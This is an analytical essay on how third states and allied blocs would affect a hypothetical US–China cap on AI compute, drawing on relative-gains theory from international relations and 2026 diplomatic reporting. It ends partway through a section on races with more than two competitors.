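# Third states and allied blocs in a US–China cap on AI compute

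## What a US–China compute cap would limit and who stands outside it

A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the processing power that a state may hold for artificial intelligence (AI), or that a developer may use to train one AI system. Some researchers who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI favour such limits because AI chips are physical objects made in a handful of factories, so they are easier to count and withhold than software. The United States and China lead the field, so a serious cap would need both of them. It would not by itself bind the other 190 or so governments, which could keep buying chips. Several of them are allies of one side.

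As of early December 2026, no US–China cap on AI compute exists, and neither government has announced talks on one. Claims about a cap's effects therefore rest on published proposals, models of cooperation between rivals, and older arms treaties.

### What there is to cap

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Its basic unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Total FLOP measures the amount of computation done, while FLOP per second measures speed. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 data-centre chips with the same processing power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how inspectors might enforce AI agreements, puts a 10-megawatt facility at about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

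The choice of what to cap matters because a smaller cluster can complete the same training run by running longer. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 H100s would complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days, and 10,000 would take about 290 days.

A limit of 10^25 FLOP per training run would forbid any larger run, however many chips the developer had. It would not limit the national stock of chips, so the state could keep buying them, train many smaller systems and serve finished ones to millions of users. A limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents per cluster, the group of chips wired together for one task, would allow larger runs but could stretch a very large one over most of a year. A rich state could still own a hundred such clusters, so the limit's strength would depend on how well engineers could split one run among separate sites. A limit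 on the national stock would cover both training and everyday use, but it would not stop a government from using its whole allowance for one very large run.

Inspectors would also have different jobs under the two caps. For a cap on training runs, they must know what the chips are doing. For a stock cap, they must find the chips, and little is known about where most of them are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, on 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing only 15% of them, though it had searched only for large sites. Hundreds of thousands of chips, possibly millions, have no known owner.

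The compute threshold for a given dangerous capability may fall as methods improve, so a capability that only American and Chinese developers can reach in one year may be within reach of a dozen countries some years later. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden facilities to be the first part of enforcement to fail as the threshold drops, because small sites look like ordinary buildings.

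### Level and ratio

A bilateral cap on chip stocks has to set both a level and a compute ratio. The level is the amount of compute the parties may hold, which determines how much dangerous work anyone can do. The compute ratio is one side's permitted compute divided by the other's, which determines who stays ahead. Any rule negotiators choose for one also changes the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States holds 10 million H100-equivalents and China 2 million.

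| Rule | United States (millions) | China (millions) | Total (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze both stocks | 10 | 2 | 12 | 5 to 1 |
| Halve both stocks | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 to 1 |
| Remove 1 million from each | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 to 1 |
| Same ceiling of 10 million for each | 10 | up to 10 | up to 20 | down to 1 to 1 |

Equal treatment can mean several incompatible things. If both countries were capped at the American level, total compute could rise by two thirds, which would defeat much of the cap's purpose. Capping both at the Chinese level would require the United States to scrap four of every five chips. A common limit on training runs avoids some of this problem because it gives both sides the same maximum run without fixing the ratio of their chip stocks.

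The trailing party in a freeze worries that a temporary lag will become permanent. Chinese officials have not discussed compute ratios in these terms. But Foreign Minister Wang Yi, explaining the principles agreed with Washington in September 2026, said that neither side should stand above the other or seek a one-sided absolute advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, an article from a Chinese state-media supplement. He was describing the relationship in general, but a signed ratio of 5 to 1 would be hard to reconcile with that principle. A freeze would also require the Chinese government to accept a disadvantage that American export controls helped to create. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the most advanced processor Chinese buyers can obtain under approved export licences is Nvidia's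 H200.

The danger for the leading party is that the ratio of its compute to its rival's will narrow. In May 2026, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary and the American lead in the AI talks, called keeping the lead over China "of utmost importance" (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In September he went further and warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Officials who think this way will consider the ratio before the absolute level of compute.

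### Absolute and relative gains

International relations theorists distinguish between a state's absolute gain from an agreement, which is how much better off the agreement leaves it, and its relative gain, which is that amount minus the other state's gain. Suppose a cap lowers the risk of an AI disaster, a benefit worth 4 points to the United States and 6 to China. The American relative gain is 4 − 6 = −2. Leaders who care only about absolute gains would sign. But if American leaders count each point by which China's gain exceeds their own as a loss of three points, the deal is worth 4 − (3 × 2) = −2 to them, and they would reject it even though it would make their country safer.

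Each side has to measure these gains against what would have happened without the agreement, which nobody knows. If American officials expect the ratio of US to Chinese compute to widen from 5 to 7 without a cap, a freeze at 5 looks to them like a relative loss. If Chinese officials expect to narrow it to 3, the same freeze looks like a relative loss to them too. If both sides sincerely believe their forecasts, any ratio will look like a concession to at least one of them, and only the absolute gain in safety could persuade both to agree.

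Something like this divergence seems to be real. Bessent said in November that Chinese chip makers were "probably many years behind", according to TechRadar. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the United States has the advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He also thinks such competition complicates any talks on cooperation, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

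### States outside the cap

Adding third states, meaning any states other than the United States and China, to the two-player example has opposing effects. In the theory of cooperation, fear of a rival's larger gain weakens as the number of states grows, because a government that loses a little ground to one rival may be gaining on several others. That result comes from settings such as trade, where the parties gain by doing something together. Under a cap, the two parties gain by both holding back, while other states remain free not to. Suppose that third states hold 3 million H100-equivalents in the example above, or 20% of the world's 15 million. If the two capped parties halve their stocks, the third states' share rises to 33% even if they buy no more chips. They may then buy more because the two largest customers have left the market, and this kind of growth is called leakage. The first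 of two questions that a bilateral cap raises is whether having more states still weakens the fear of a rival's gain under these conditions.

The other concerns allies. If 2 million of those 3 million H100-equivalents belong to American allies, the ratio is 5 to 1 between the United States and China alone and 6 to 1 if the allies are counted with the United States. Chinese negotiators would have reason to insist on the second figure, and American negotiators would have reason to resist it. It is also not obvious whose compute a chip is, since it can be located in one country, owned by a company from another and used by customers in a third.

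American policy already treats compute abroad as part of the contest with China. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). According to TechRadar, the restriction targeted Chinese organisations that rent capacity in overseas data centres instead of buying restricted hardware. Four days later President Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the country (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). If he carried that out, there would be less American-owned compute in third states to dispute.

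### US–China talks on AI in 2026

The two governments talked about AI more in the autumn of 2026 than before. Teams under Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, agreed to set up an AI dialogue and held its first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The announcement came at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week.

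The official texts are short. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, a further exchange by November, and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, printed the passage alongside the Chinese version. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, not a technical threshold. The Chinese text calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" but otherwise matches in substance. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the dialogue alongside tariff reductions and giant panda exchanges.

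In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also confirmed the direct channel for serious incidents and said nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries. He had earlier named uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups as possible topics, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

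Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA pointed out that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Trump announced the same day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he gave no details or date, KJZZ reported. The second session of the Bessent–He dialogue was due by the end of the month, but it is unclear from published accounts of the summit whether a separate session took place.

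None of this limits how many chips either country may own or how large a system its companies may train, and the American side has ruled out such limits. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA. Xi was less blunt at the White House in September, where he described economic competition between the two countries as a race in which each tries to catch up with the other, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. He did not refuse outright to slow down, but he did not offer to either. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, said that the United Nations should have a central role in AI governance, which would include third states from the start and fits poorly with a two-party cap. McGuire judged that September's modest results might already be close to the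 most that the relationship could bear, and little in the November announcements contradicts him.

### Published proposals

The proposals for actual limits come from researchers and campaigners, and most aim at international agreements wider than a pact between two states. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of these proposals. A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, would cap chip production and gather existing chips into monitored facilities (Scher and colleagues, 2025). Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) also propose production caps, with export controls on AI chips and the equipment used to make them. Aguirre (2025) would require developers to get an authority's approval before a training run and to provide cryptographic proof of what they had trained.

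This literature covers outsiders less than it covers cheating by the parties. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the draft by Scher and colleagues restricts cloud access for states that have not joined, and five contain no export controls. Under those five, a state that declined to sign could keep buying chips unless some other rule stopped the sale.

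## Why relative gains matter less when there are more states

Whether outsiders help or hurt a deal between Washington and Beijing depends partly on how much each government minds the other gaining more. Joseph Grieco, a political scientist at Duke University, put that worry into a formula in 1988, in *Realist Theory and the Problem of International Cooperation*:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is what a state gets from an agreement, W is what its partner gets, and k is the weight the state gives each point of the gap between V and W. U is what the agreement is worth to the state after accounting for that gap. A state with k = 0 cares only about its own payoff. The American leaders in the earlier example, who refused a cap worth 4 to them and 6 to China, had k = 3.

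Grieco was defending realism, which holds that states watch each other's power closely because no government above them protects them. He expected k to be higher between old adversaries than between allies, and higher on security than on economic matters. A US–China deal on compute meets both conditions for a higher k.

Collecting the terms gives U = (1 + k)V − kW, so the state gains from the deal only if V is more than k/(1 + k) times W. With k = 3 that fraction is three quarters, so the American leaders would refuse a gain of 4 when China gains 6 but accept anything above 4.5. The fraction, written r below, is the weight on relative gains. It is easier to work with than k because it runs from 0, for a state that ignores gaps, towards 1, for a state that cares only about them.

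### Two rivals

Realists used this kind of reasoning to argue that fear of a partner's larger gain blocks much cooperation between states. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, disputed most of this argument but agreed that concern for relative gains hinders cooperation when two states face each other alone. In that case, he found, the concern also gives theorists a good reason to model world politics as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. Snidal added that the concern matters much less if the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with.

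An example with invented payoffs helps to show why by comparing the prisoner's dilemma with the stag hunt, a game in which cooperation is easier. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, describes hunters who all eat well if they hold their places around a stag, though any of them can leave to catch a rabbit. Each hunter prefers the stag, so the only reason to leave is fear that someone else will. The table gives one state's payoffs in both games, before and after subtracting half of its partner's payoff (r = 0.5).

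| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | With r = 0.5 | Stag hunt | With r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state cheats alone | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Neither cheats | 3 | 1.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Both cheat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The partner cheats alone | 1 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |

In the original stag hunt, a state that trusts its partner to comply has no reason to cheat, because mutual compliance is worth 4 and cheating alone is worth 3. If each state subtracts half the other's payoff from its own, mutual compliance is worth only 2 and cheating alone is worth 2.5. This concern for relative gains turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, even though the underlying payoffs are the same.

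The damage is still smaller than in the game that started as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the states play repeatedly, and each responds to a single act of cheating by cheating in every later round. A state then complies if it cares enough about later rounds. In the original prisoner's dilemma, it must value the next round at least 50% as much as the present one. With r = 0.5, that threshold rises to 80%, while in the transformed stag hunt it is 33%. So two governments that share a strong interest in avoiding an AI disaster could tolerate a fair amount of rivalry, provided they expect to keep dealing with each other.

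Even this fails at r = 1, because each state's payoff is then its own gain minus the other's. Any split that gives one state a positive payoff gives the other an equally large negative one.

### Adding states that stay outside the deal

Snidal's better-known finding is that the relative-gains problem shrinks when more than two states compete. The formula below simplifies the argument and is not Snidal's own model, but it shows the mechanism.

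Suppose two states make a deal in which the first gains a, its partner gains b, and the outsiders gain nothing. The first state divides its concern about relative gains among all its rivals. It places a share w, called the partner's threat weight, on its partner and the remaining 1 − w on the outsiders combined.

Against the partner, the first state's relative gain is a − b. Against each outsider it is simply a, because outsiders get nothing. Weighting the two gives w(a − b) + (1 − w)a, which simplifies to a − wb. The state also cares about its own gain for its own sake, with weight 1 − r, so the whole deal is worth (1 − r)a + r(a − wb) to it, or

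a − r·w·b

With two states, w is 1 and the expression is Grieco's formula on a different scale. If there are n states and each rival counts equally, w = 1/(n − 1).

In the most hostile case, r = 1, a state whose partner gains 10 must gain at least 10 itself to accept if there are two states, 5 if there are three, and 2 if there are six. With six states, a state that gains 2 falls 8 behind its partner but pulls 2 ahead of each of the other four. It gives each of its five rivals a fifth of its concern, so it breaks even: the loss is 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 and the gain is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6.

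The partner does the same calculation, so the formula also gives the range of splits that both can accept. With two states and r = 1, both accept only an equal split. With three equal rivals, one side can take up to twice as much as the other, and with six, up to five times as much. This range probably matters more in practice than the minimum, because negotiators never know exactly what an agreement will be worth to each side, and a deal that works only if the gains are identical will rarely get signed.

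Having more states also makes cheating easier to deter. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma above, with r = 0.5, a state in a two-state world had to value the next round at least 80% as much as the present one to keep cooperating. That threshold falls to 67% with three states and 57% with six, close to the 50% that applies when no state cares about relative gains.

### When one rival carries most of the weight

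This argument assumes that a state fears all its rivals equally, which is rarely true. Suppose a state gives its partner a weight of w = 0.9 and splits the remaining 0.1 among all other states. With r = 1, the state must now gain at least 9 to accept a deal that gives its partner 10. That minimum is the same whether there are ten other states or 190.

| Rivals (r = 1) | Threat weight on the partner | Least acceptable gain if the partner gains 10 | Most unequal split both accept |
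|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 10 | 1 to 1 |
| Two, equally feared | 0.5 | 5 | 2 to 1 |
| Five, equally feared | 0.2 | 2 | 5 to 1 |
| Any number, one feared far more | 0.9 | 9 | 1.1 to 1 |

The last row assumes that each partner gives the other a weight of 0.9. The two are then in almost the same position as if they were the only states, even though there are many others.

Snidal concluded that the general realist case against cooperation cannot rest on relative gains, though they may still influence who cooperates with whom if a few states matter more than the rest. The formula suggests that a leading state that puts 0.9 of its concern on its main rival and 0.01 on a smaller state would want at least 9 from a deal that gives the rival 10, but only 0.1 from a deal that gives the smaller state 10. It would therefore accept generous terms with many smaller states but bargain hard with its main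 rival, whose cooperation it needs most.

### The 1993 exchange

Snidal's central result is that relative gains have less impact as the number of states grows. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it. Snidal defended his analysis and offered an additional proof that his result does not depend on the assumptions Grieco objected to.

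The simple formula cannot settle that dispute, but it shows which assumptions the result depends on. More states make a deal easier for two separate reasons. First, each new rival draws some of a state's concern away from its partner (dilution). Second, a state that falls behind its partner can weigh that loss against its gains over everyone else (offset).

A realist could reject either one. Grieco thought that states are defensive, meaning that they fear falling behind but do not seek leads for their own sake. For such a state, moving ahead of Brazil does not make up for falling behind China. Dilution does not follow automatically either, because a government that discovers a new rival may fear the old one as much as before.

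The least acceptable gain depends a good deal on these assumptions. If k = 3 and the partner gains 10, it is 7.5 with two states. With six equally feared states, it drops to 1.5 if both dilution and offset operate, and to 3.75 if leads count for nothing and only dilution is left. If leads count for nothing and the four newcomers also do not reduce concern about the original rival, it stays at 7.5.

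Having more rivals probably dilutes a state's concern about each one to some degree, since intelligence services and defence budgets are limited and officials who must watch five rivals cannot give each the attention they once gave one. It is harder to believe that gains against one rival offset losses to another when survival is at stake. Snidal therefore seems right that relative gains matter less when there are more states, but his result is a much less secure guide to how much less they matter.

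Another objection concerns who benefits from the deal. CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds, carries a project summary whose author complains that Snidal models only two states cooperating while others stay outside. The author reports, from a master's dissertation, that Snidal's conclusions fail for public goods among many states, meaning benefits that nobody can keep from the rest. The summary gives no proof and a dissertation is thin support, but the point is easy to check in the simple formula. If an agreement gives every state the same gain g, each state's relative gain is zero against everyone, so the deal is worth (1 − r)g whatever the threat weight. With g = 10 and r = 0.5, the deal is worth 5 whether the world has two states or two hundred.

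So the number of states matters only if the partners get something that outsiders do not, as they usually do when two countries cut tariffs on each other. A lower risk of an AI catastrophe mostly doesn't meet this condition, because other countries would be safer too.

### Differences or percentages

The formula compares gains by subtraction. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, argues that states compare percentages instead. Suppose one state holds 75 units of some capability and another holds 15, and a deal adds 5 to each. The gap between them is 60 before and after, so a state that subtracts sees no relative loss. But the larger holding grows by 6.7% and the smaller by 33%, so the ratio between them falls from 5 to 4.

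Mosher's assumption seems better for compute, because one developer's advantage over another in training speed depends on the ratio of their chip stocks, not the difference between them.

The leading state demands much more if it compares gains as percentages. If it holds five times as much as its partner, its least acceptable gain is five times as large as before. When its partner gains 10 and r = 1, it needs 50 in a world of two states, 25 with three and 10 with six. So the leader will accept an equal gain only once there are six states, and only if it fears the other five equally. If the trailing state also uses percentages, it becomes correspondingly easier to satisfy, and a deal that preserves the 5-to-1 ratio would suit both.

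The two sides may use different measures, however, and each has an obvious reason to choose the one that favours it. Suppose the leader measures relative position as a ratio and the follower measures it as a difference. In a world of two states with r = 1, the leader insists on at least five times the follower's gain, while the follower refuses to accept less than the leader gets. With three states, each equally worried about the other two, the leader demands 2.5 times the follower's gain and the follower allows only 2 times. They can agree on a split once there is a fourth equally feared state. But if each puts 0.9 of its concern on the other, the leader demands 4.5 times the follower's gain and the follower allows only 1.1 times, so they cannot agree however many small states share the remaining concern. American officials who talk about keeping a lead and Chinese officials who reject one-sided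 advantage could end up in this position without either being unreasonable.

Mosher's other objection is that, although a theorist can add states to a model at will, the number of real states now rises because existing ones break up, as the Soviet Union did. Suppose a rival with 100 units splits into two states of 50, each of which attracts half the concern that the undivided rival did. A deal that gives one of them 10 units enlarges it by 20%, whereas the same 10 units would have enlarged the undivided rival by 10%. Half the concern applied to twice the percentage gain gives the same result, so the additional state has not made the deal any easier. Mosher's general conclusion is more cautious than this example. He argues that relative-gains concerns can continue to inhibit cooperation under many conditions as the number of states increases. He applies the reasoning in reverse to states that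 merge, using the European Union as his example.

The break-up argument is weaker for AI compute because new holders of compute are existing countries that buy chips, and their purchases don't make the United States or China smaller. They are additional states in the sense Snidal's result requires. But they start with very little compute, so a government that looks at how much compute each state holds would give them little weight.

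### Whether a lead can become force

So far k, and therefore r, has described a government's attitudes. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, attributes concern for relative gains to the constraints states face. In his model, states care directly only about how well they themselves do over the long run. If fighting would do little enough damage to be a real option, a state that gains more today can use the advantage against its partner tomorrow, so the partner has good reason to refuse the deal. If fighting would do too much damage, states with the same preferences can go ahead with the deal, because the advantage can't be used that way.

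*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post by the political scientist Steven Miller, explains the idea with a comparison from economics. Economists assume that firms maximise profit under both monopoly and perfect competition, and they attribute differences in firms' behaviour to the market. Drawing on a later article by Powell, Miller adds that theorists need to explain how much states care about relative gains, and that the balance between attack and defence is probably part of the explanation.

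A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how k could arise this way. Suppose each point of a rival's lead raises by one percentage point the chance that it will start and win a war, and that losing the war would lower a state's payoff by 50. Each point of the lead then lowers the state's expected payoff by 0.5, which gives k = 0.5 and r = 1/3. If a war would ruin the winner as well, a lead hardly changes the chance of an attack, and k is close to zero.

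Because r and w are multiplied together, lowering either has the same effect on a deal. Two states alone with r = 0.2 can accept the same splits as six equally feared states with r = 1. A US–China cap might therefore not need many other powers if both governments believed that the side with more compute could not turn it into a decisive military advantage.

Their nuclear weapons are a reason to think so, since a war between them would be ruinous for both. But some officials appear to believe that AI could change that, and Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race implies an r very close to 1. Whether he is right depends on facts about future AI systems that nobody knows yet, such as whether a year's lead would let one side disable the other's forces without risking retaliation. Powell's model implies that negotiators should argue about that question before they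 argue about shares.

In the 1993 exchange, Grieco called Powell's model constructive but said it leaves out important additional sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Even without a war, a country that falls behind in AI might lose export markets, influence over technical standards, or the ability to refuse a richer rival's demands. Nuclear weapons on both sides would not remove these risks, so r would probably stay above zero even if officials stopped worrying about a surprise attack.

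Miller also discusses the political scientist Harrison Wagner's more radical view that when two states bargain over how to divide something, every gain is relative, since a larger share for one is a smaller share for the other. Miller's example is the 1993 agreement between China and India on their disputed border, which reaffirmed the existing line. India accepted less than it wanted, and Miller counts that as a relative loss. He treats any goodwill that followed as a benefit of the agreement, separate from the division itself.

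That distinction fits a compute cap rather well. The US and China would compete over the compute ratio, but both would benefit from a lower risk of disaster whatever the ratio. Having more states doesn't make the ratio less of a contest between these two, but it can make each care less about losing that contest.

### Shifting alliances

*Trading with the Enemy* (Liberman 1996) gives a more political reason why the number of states should matter. When there are several great powers, alliances shift. A state that cuts trade with a rival to keep it weak cannot be sure that losing the trade will make it safer, because its rivals and allies may later switch sides. Liberman also expects relative gains from trade to be small between the countries that threaten each other most, and points out that economic conflict can itself worsen a threat.

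He tested the idea on Britain's trade with Germany before the First World War and American trade with Japan before the Second, and concluded that relative economic gains did not matter much under multipolarity. He also criticised earlier studies for treating any policy that disadvantaged a foreign competitor as evidence of security fears, when the government may only have wanted its own people to be richer. That criticism is fair, and it also applies to much of the current argument about chip policy.

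In both of Liberman's cases the trading partners later went to war, so his evidence shows how governments behaved but not that they were wise. He forecast that security-motivated fears of relative gains would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War. That forecast has held up poorly for advanced chips, which the United States restricts for China largely on security grounds. His reasoning could still hold, because he ties it to multipolarity and fluid alliances, whereas AI compute has two leaders and neither can expect the other to become its ally.

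The trade cases also differ from a cap because other suppliers existed. If Britain had refused to trade with Germany, German firms could have found some of the same goods elsewhere, so refusal would have denied Germany only part of the gain. That weakens the case for withholding trade, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to a cap, because China can get American restraint only from the United States.

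### More members and more outsiders

Oye seems to reach the opposite conclusion from Snidal, that cooperation gets harder as the number of states rises. In his account, cooperation depends on the payoffs, the prospect of future dealings and the number of players. States enforce agreements by responding in kind, so they must be able to detect cheating and direct their response at the cheater. When there are only two states, each knows who cheated and can retaliate directly. Among twenty, cheating is harder to spot, and the obvious punishment, abandoning the agreement, also hurts the nineteen that complied. Each of them may prefer to leave the punishing to another state.

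Oye and Snidal are largely counting different states. Milner (1992), in *International Theories of Cooperation Among Nations*, a review of the literature, noted that it was unclear whether Oye's hypothesis should count all potential cooperators, only those who negotiate, or only those who end up agreeing. Oye's argument about punishment makes most sense for the members of an agreement. Snidal's result, at least in the simple version given here, depends on the number of rivals in the whole system, including those outside the agreement. Both claims can be true, and together they would favour agreements with few members in a world with many powers.

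A cap between the United States and China would have the smallest membership possible. Oye says that breaking a large problem into bilateral or regional deals makes cooperation easier but yields smaller gains. A two-party cap would achieve less than a wider one because it would not limit any other country's compute.

Grieco, the realist whom Snidal was answering, remarked in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, also from 1988, that a state worried about gaps might prefer more partners, since it could make up for a bad bargain with a stronger one through better bargains with weaker ones. This is the same offset mechanism, with partners in place of outsiders, and it has the same problem when threat weights are unequal. A state that falls 4 points behind a rival with a weight of 0.9 suffers a weighted loss of 3.6. To make that up against partners whose weights total 0.1, it would have to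 get 36 points ahead of them.

### Two leaders in compute

How much this effect applies to the United States and China depends mainly on w, which nobody has measured. One crude approach is to assume that each government fears other states in proportion to the chips they hold. In the earlier invented example, the United States holds 10 million H100-equivalents, China 2 million and third states 3 million. Washington would then put 2/5 of its concern, or 0.4, on China, while Beijing would put 10/13, or 0.77, on the United States. Third states would therefore reduce Washington's concern about China's gains much more than Beijing's concern about American gains.

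The Chinese figure is believable, and it rises to 0.92 if Beijing adds the 2 million chips in allied countries to the American total. The American figure is implausible because it implies that officials in Washington fear a chip in an allied country as much as one in China. When they talk about losing the AI race, they name only China as the possible winner. They are presumably judging which state could overtake the US, and today's holdings don't show this well. A weight of 0.9 or more on each side seems a better guess than 0.4.

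Even a weight of 0.9 can matter for a deal that is close to acceptable. Take the cap worth 4 to the United States and 6 to China, with k = 3 and so r = 0.75. If China were America's only rival, the deal would be worth 4 − 0.75 × 6 = −0.5 on the rescaled formula, and American leaders would refuse it. With w = 0.9 it is worth −0.05, so they would still narrowly refuse. With w = 0.8 it is worth 0.4, and they would sign. A modest shift of concern towards other countries could therefore make a nearly acceptable agreement acceptable, but not one in which China gained twice as much as the United States.

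Milner gives a reason not to treat any of these weights as fixed. She argues that theories which treat states as single actors depend on unstated assumptions about domestic politics, and that studying domestic politics would probably bring the biggest advances in explaining cooperation. A national security official who sees every Chinese advance as an American loss has a very different r from a chip company that wants to sell to Chinese customers. If the president listens to one rather than the other, that could change r more than the arrival of several new AI powers would change w.

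Threat weights may also fall over time if better methods let more countries develop dangerous capabilities, giving both leaders other countries to worry about. By Snidal's reasoning, each leader should then be more tolerant of the other's gains. But his result, in the form given here, assumes that outsiders gain nothing from the deal, and countries that are free to build while the two leaders hold back would gain a lot.

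## Why mutual restraint costs more when others stay uncapped

Snidal's result applies to deals such as tariff cuts, in which both partners gain relative to countries that take no part. Under a compute cap, both parties give something up and lose ground to every country outside it. The presence of outsiders therefore makes a cap harder to accept, even though it makes a trade deal more attractive.

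### The price of a cap

The model below is new, and no published study has tested it. It adapts the formula for trade deals, a − r·w·b, to a deal in which both sides lose compute.

Suppose a cap makes a state give up compute worth c and its rival give up compute worth d. It also makes a disaster less likely, which is worth s to the state. As before, r is the weight the state puts on relative gains, and w is the share of that concern that falls on the rival. For now, assume third states build no more than they would have built without the cap.

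The state's position changes by d − c against its rival and by −c against each third state. Weighting the two gives w(d − c) − (1 − w)c, which simplifies to wd − c. The state also minds losing c for its own sake, with weight 1 − r, so the total effect of the lost compute is −(1 − r)c + r(wd − c), or −c + r·w·d. The cap is worth accepting if the safety benefit outweighs that loss:

s > c − r·w·d

A cap is less attractive to a state that worries less about its rival, because the rival's sacrifice then makes up for less of the state's own. The opposite is true of a trade deal, where the partner's gain counts against the deal, so worrying less about the partner makes the deal more attractive.

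Here r applies only to compute, and the safety benefit counts in full. In the trade formula, a benefit that every state shares counts for only 1 − r of its value, so leaders with r = 1 would not give up any chips to save their own country from destruction. That is hard to believe even of very competitive leaders. Applying r to safety as well would mean dividing the required benefit by 1 − r, which doubles it when r = 0.5.

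Suppose r = 1, the United States gives up 10 and China gives up 4. If each is concerned only with the other (w = 1), the United States needs a safety benefit of more than 10 − 4 = 6 to accept the cap. China's threshold is 4 − 10 = −6, so it would accept the cap even if the cap made it slightly less safe, because the United States gives up so much more. If half of each side's concern lies with third states (w = 0.5), the thresholds rise to 10 − 2 = 8 for the United States and 4 − 5 = −1 for China.

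| Case (r = 1) | Benefit the United States needs | Benefit China needs | Sum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each counts only the other (w = 1) | 6 | −6 | 0 | 12 |
| w = 0.9 | 6.4 | −5 | 1.4 | 11.4 |
| w = 0.5 | 8 | −1 | 7 | 9 |
| w = 0.9, with leakage of 4 to one third state | 6.8 | −4.6 | 2.2 | 11.4 |
| w = 0.5, with leakage of 4 to one third state | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |

With w = 0.5, the two sides have less reason to argue over how the burden is split. Moving one unit of it from the United States to China lowers the American requirement by 1 + r·w and raises the Chinese one by the same amount, which is 2 units when each side counts only the other and 1.5 when w = 0.5. But both requirements are higher at w = 0.5, and the gap between them is narrower only because China's rose by more.

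Equal cuts show more clearly that each side needs a larger safety benefit when others stay uncapped. If each side gives up 7 and compares itself only with the other, neither loses ground or needs anything in return. With w = 0.5, each needs a safety benefit of 3.5. The same thing happens if governments compare percentages, as Mosher thinks they do. When both halve their stocks, the ratio between them doesn't change, and they lose ground only to third states.

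Concern about relative gains makes a cap easier to accept here. A United States that cared only about its own compute (r = 0) would require a safety benefit of 10, whatever China gave up. With r = 1 and China as the only rival it watched, it would accept 6. Two hostile governments that watch mainly each other may therefore be better placed to limit an arms race than to open their markets. If w is about 0.9, which seemed a reasonable guess for Washington and Beijing, third states add only 0.4 to the safety benefit the United States requires and 1 to the benefit China requires.

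### Adding leakage

If third states build more because the two leaders hold back, the condition gains a term:

s > c − r·w·d + r·L

The weighted leakage, L, is each third state's extra compute multiplied by its threat weight, summed over all third states.

Suppose the cap leads third states to add compute worth 4. If one country has all the remaining weight of 0.5 and adds all the compute, L is 2, and the requirements rise to 10 for the United States and 1 for China. If five countries share both the weight and the compute equally, each has a weight of 0.1 and adds 0.8, so L is 0.4. The United States and China therefore have more reason to worry when one country adds the compute than when several split the same amount.

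The effect reverses if the third state joins the cap. If it had given up 4 instead of adding 4, the American requirement would have been 8 − 2 = 6 and the Chinese requirement −1 − 2 = −3. The cap would then burden the United States no more than it did when China was its only concern.

L measures only lost position. Extra compute abroad may also be dangerous in itself, which would reduce s. That would hurt even two governments that cared only about each other.

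### Races with more than two competitors

The size of s depends partly on how much danger remains when other countries stay uncapped. No model seems to estimate this for a two-country cap, but several estimate how danger changes with the number of competitors.

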